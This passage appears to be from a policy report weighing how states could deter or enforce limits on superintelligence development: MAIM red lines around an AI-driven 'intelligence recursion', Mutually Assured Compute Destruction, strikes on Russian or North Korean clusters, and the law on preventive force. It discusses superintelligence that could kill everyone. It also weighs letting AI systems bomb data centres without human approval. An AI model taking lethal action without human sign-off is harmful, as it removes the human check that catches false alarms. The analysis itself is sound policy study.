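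Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. In a recursion, a huge number of AI systems do AI research and development without humans, designing the next generation of AI. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, had objected that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections.

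They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested, without giving an exact threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave.

The comparison with law is weak. Courts decide what "reasonable" means in a particular case, but no court that both sides accept would decide whether a Russian laboratory had begun a recursion. The power grid is somewhat better evidence, though rivals may have spared it for other reasons. An attack that blacks out a country is also obvious to everyone, whereas a laboratory can hand its research over to AI one task at a time.

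The critics' other main concern is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American data centre was riskier than accepting American dominance. The RAND authors add that a state would be about as badly off giving up a project as losing it to an attack, so it may as well keep going and hope to finish first.

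Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think agreed steps and regular talks would make a panicked attack less likely. A state determined to continue would at least have to spend money on protecting its project, and ignoring each warning would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of talks and early warnings, but it does not show that the last step, a physical attack on a nuclear power, is a credible threat.

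Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a preventive war. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would gather better intelligence, keep up its own research and protect its infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry resilient, so that an attacker would gain little. These policies suit a world in which AI causes many separate harms, but stronger infrastructure would be of little use if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

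### Would members carry out the threat?

*AI 2040* uses Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD) to try to avoid the problem of having to hit hundreds of targets. MACD puts each side's data centres within the other's reach. It is meant to make progress reversible, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the chips that the other has added since the deal began.

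Tom Davidson of Forethought is most worried that a government able to destroy a violator's data centres would choose not to. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China could expect to lose its own in return. If it raced instead, both countries would keep their data centres and China would still have a chance of winning. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but in MACD it would discourage the injured side from enforcing the deal.

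Destroying the data centres would not restore a fair race either. By 2040 Plan A would give the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent. Each country would also have stored chips that the other could not reach, roughly equal to what it owned before the deal. If the two destroyed all other compute, the United States would have 80 per cent of what remained and China 8 per cent. China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. The United States could also have copied its best models to safety beforehand.

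The damage would reach far beyond AI companies. The other side would have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and its robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax controls on its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against the destruction of most industry. A government would accept such losses only if it remained convinced that a fast race would be disastrous, and a new president might not share that belief.

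Davidson suggests that one possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. This would make the threat more believable but also remove the person who might notice a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

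A coalition that threatened Russia would face the same difficulty in a simpler form. In the case above where extinction is unlikely, a strike would avert 164 million expected deaths but cause 250 million, a net loss of 86 million lives. A threat that persuaded Russia to stop would avert all 410 million deaths expected from the project, without a war. Even if the coalition had to strike whenever the threat failed, the threat would be worth making if it had more than about a one in six chance of working.

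If Russia defied the threat, the coalition would do better not to strike. Russia could work this out and might ignore the threat. The coalition could try to bind itself in advance by stationing forces nearby or making public promises that leaders would be ashamed to break. These steps would make it riskier for Russia to assume the coalition was bluffing, but they would also make a mistake harder to undo.

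### Russia and North Korea

The objection about hundreds of targets hardly applies here. Two sites housed all of Yandex's AI supercomputers before October 2026, and a cluster of 26,000 chips could fit in one building. A coalition with good intelligence could probably destroy an ordinary building with conventional missiles. But a cluster of this size could fit in a mine, even if frontier data centres are, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, too large and hot to hide underground easily.

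The main question is therefore how Russia or North Korea would respond. Russia's nuclear doctrine, adopted in November 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The loss of one data centre would not obviously qualify, but the doctrine is vague enough for Russia to claim afterwards that it did.

Nuclear-armed states have been attacked with conventional weapons before and have not responded with nuclear ones. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025 and Yandex's data centres in October 2026. India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire. So a nuclear response to a single conventional strike seems unlikely. But Russia was already at war with Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. If American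 missiles landed near Moscow, Russian commanders might fear that they were the start of an attack on the country's nuclear forces.

North Korea has fewer weapons and might use them sooner. A law it passed in September 2022 requires an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law also allows nuclear use when an attack on important strategic sites seems imminent. If the government expected its enemies to overthrow it, it might not believe that a bombing raid was aimed only at computers.

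North Korea could also do enormous damage without nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. Seoul, within range of thousands of North Korean guns, would also have suffered badly. The United States negotiated the plutonium freeze instead.

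Alliances make a limited strike even harder. China promised in a 1961 treaty to defend North Korea against armed attack, and Russia made a similar promise in 2024. If China belonged to the coalition, it would have to break its treaty or explain why the treaty did not apply to the strike. It would probably prefer to stop the chips at the border, which would also be much safer for everyone else.

Whether a strike could be worth the risk depends on what the coalition is trying to enforce. Under *AI 2040*, members would have far more capable AI than Russia, which could not catch up soon with a cluster of 26,000 chips. Threatening war over the cluster would be far more dangerous than the cluster itself. Members could instead use their lead to protect their networks and keep watching the project.

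Under a long halt, the same cluster could eventually become the world's most advanced AI project, and members could not resume development in response without abandoning the halt. That makes a threat easier to defend, but only for someone who shares most of MIRI's estimate of the danger. Exceeding the 16-chip limit or the 10²⁴ training limit would still be a very poor trigger for a strike. Nobody thinks Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra could kill everyone, yet it has probably already exceeded the training limit.

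*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* finds that early strikes gain the most time, but the evidence of danger is weakest then. In Russia's case, a coalition might see a building, a power line and some smuggled servers long before it knew what the developers intended. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has its parties settle disputes through an agreed procedure, to keep unnecessary attacks rare. A state that had never signed would need some similar way to answer the evidence against it, such as a single visit by inspectors from a country it trusted.

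### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. A coalition could therefore break the law just by announcing that it would bomb any forbidden data centre.

The Charter allows two main exceptions. The first is that the Security Council can authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace, which need not be an armed attack. A resolution needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia would veto any resolution to attack it, and could do so because the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to decisions on force. A resolution on North Korea could pass if China supported it and Russia abstained, but Russia's protection of the country since 2022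 makes that unlikely.

The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because Canadian rebels were using it. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

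A preemptive strike might meet that test because it answers an imminent attack, but a preventive strike would not. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a violation of the UN Charter. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general advised that a state with good arguments for preventive action should take them to the council.

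Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotage in reply can be proportionate self-defence. Current law gives this argument little support, because training a model is not an armed attack and most states do not treat it as preparation for one. The argument would be stronger if intelligence showed that Russia was about to use a model to disable other countries' nuclear forces.

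Self-defence would be harder to invoke against a project that might kill everyone by accident, because it is a response to another state's attack. A coalition might plead necessity, which sometimes excuses an illegal act when it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger, but most lawyers think it cannot excuse a breach of the UN Charter's ban on force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, and the norms may do so. But a rule that allowed preventive strikes on AI projects would also allow Russia to strike the coalition's projects.

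A treaty binds only its parties, so a state such as Russia that refused to join would not have broken the coalition's agreement. That also rules out some milder responses, because international law lets an injured state suspend certain obligations only towards a state that has wronged it. Spying is the easiest step to defend, because no general rule of international law forbids it. A cyberattack that destroyed machinery could count as a use of force, much like bombing it.

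Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, even a state with a lawful reason to fight may attack only military objectives. A target must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but applies a similar, somewhat broader definition.

A data centre used to plan missile strikes or train software for combat drones would qualify as a military target, but one that served banks, hospitals and a commercial chatbot would not unless the armed forces also used it. If they did, the attacker would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain and take care to reduce that harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centres far from cities, which would reduce deaths but would not protect customers who depended on the servers.

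These rules would make a modest military cluster a lawful target in wartime. But the coalition would want to strike a civilian laboratory on the verge of superintelligence first, and the rules might protect that laboratory until its work contributed to military action.

### A rented data centre in a third country

If Russia or North Korea ran its project on rented chips abroad, force would usually be unnecessary, because the provider could cut off access. If the host government asked the coalition for help, its consent would make even a raid by coalition forces lawful under the UN Charter.

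If the host protected the project instead, the coalition would be attacking the host's territory. The United States and several other countries claim the right to strike a threat inside a state that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. Many governments reject this doctrine, and its supporters have used it mainly against armed groups that had already carried out attacks, which is very different from striking a data centre because the coalition objects to its tenant.

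A strike on servers that Russia rents in another country would usually carry less nuclear risk than a strike inside Russia, because few governments would start a nuclear war over rented servers. Belarus is an exception, because Russia's nuclear doctrine also covers attacks on Belarus and Moscow says it has stationed nuclear weapons there. In most other countries, the greater danger would be misidentifying the customer. Russia could use a front company to hide its involvement, and the coalition could as easily mistake an unrelated business for a front and bomb its servers.
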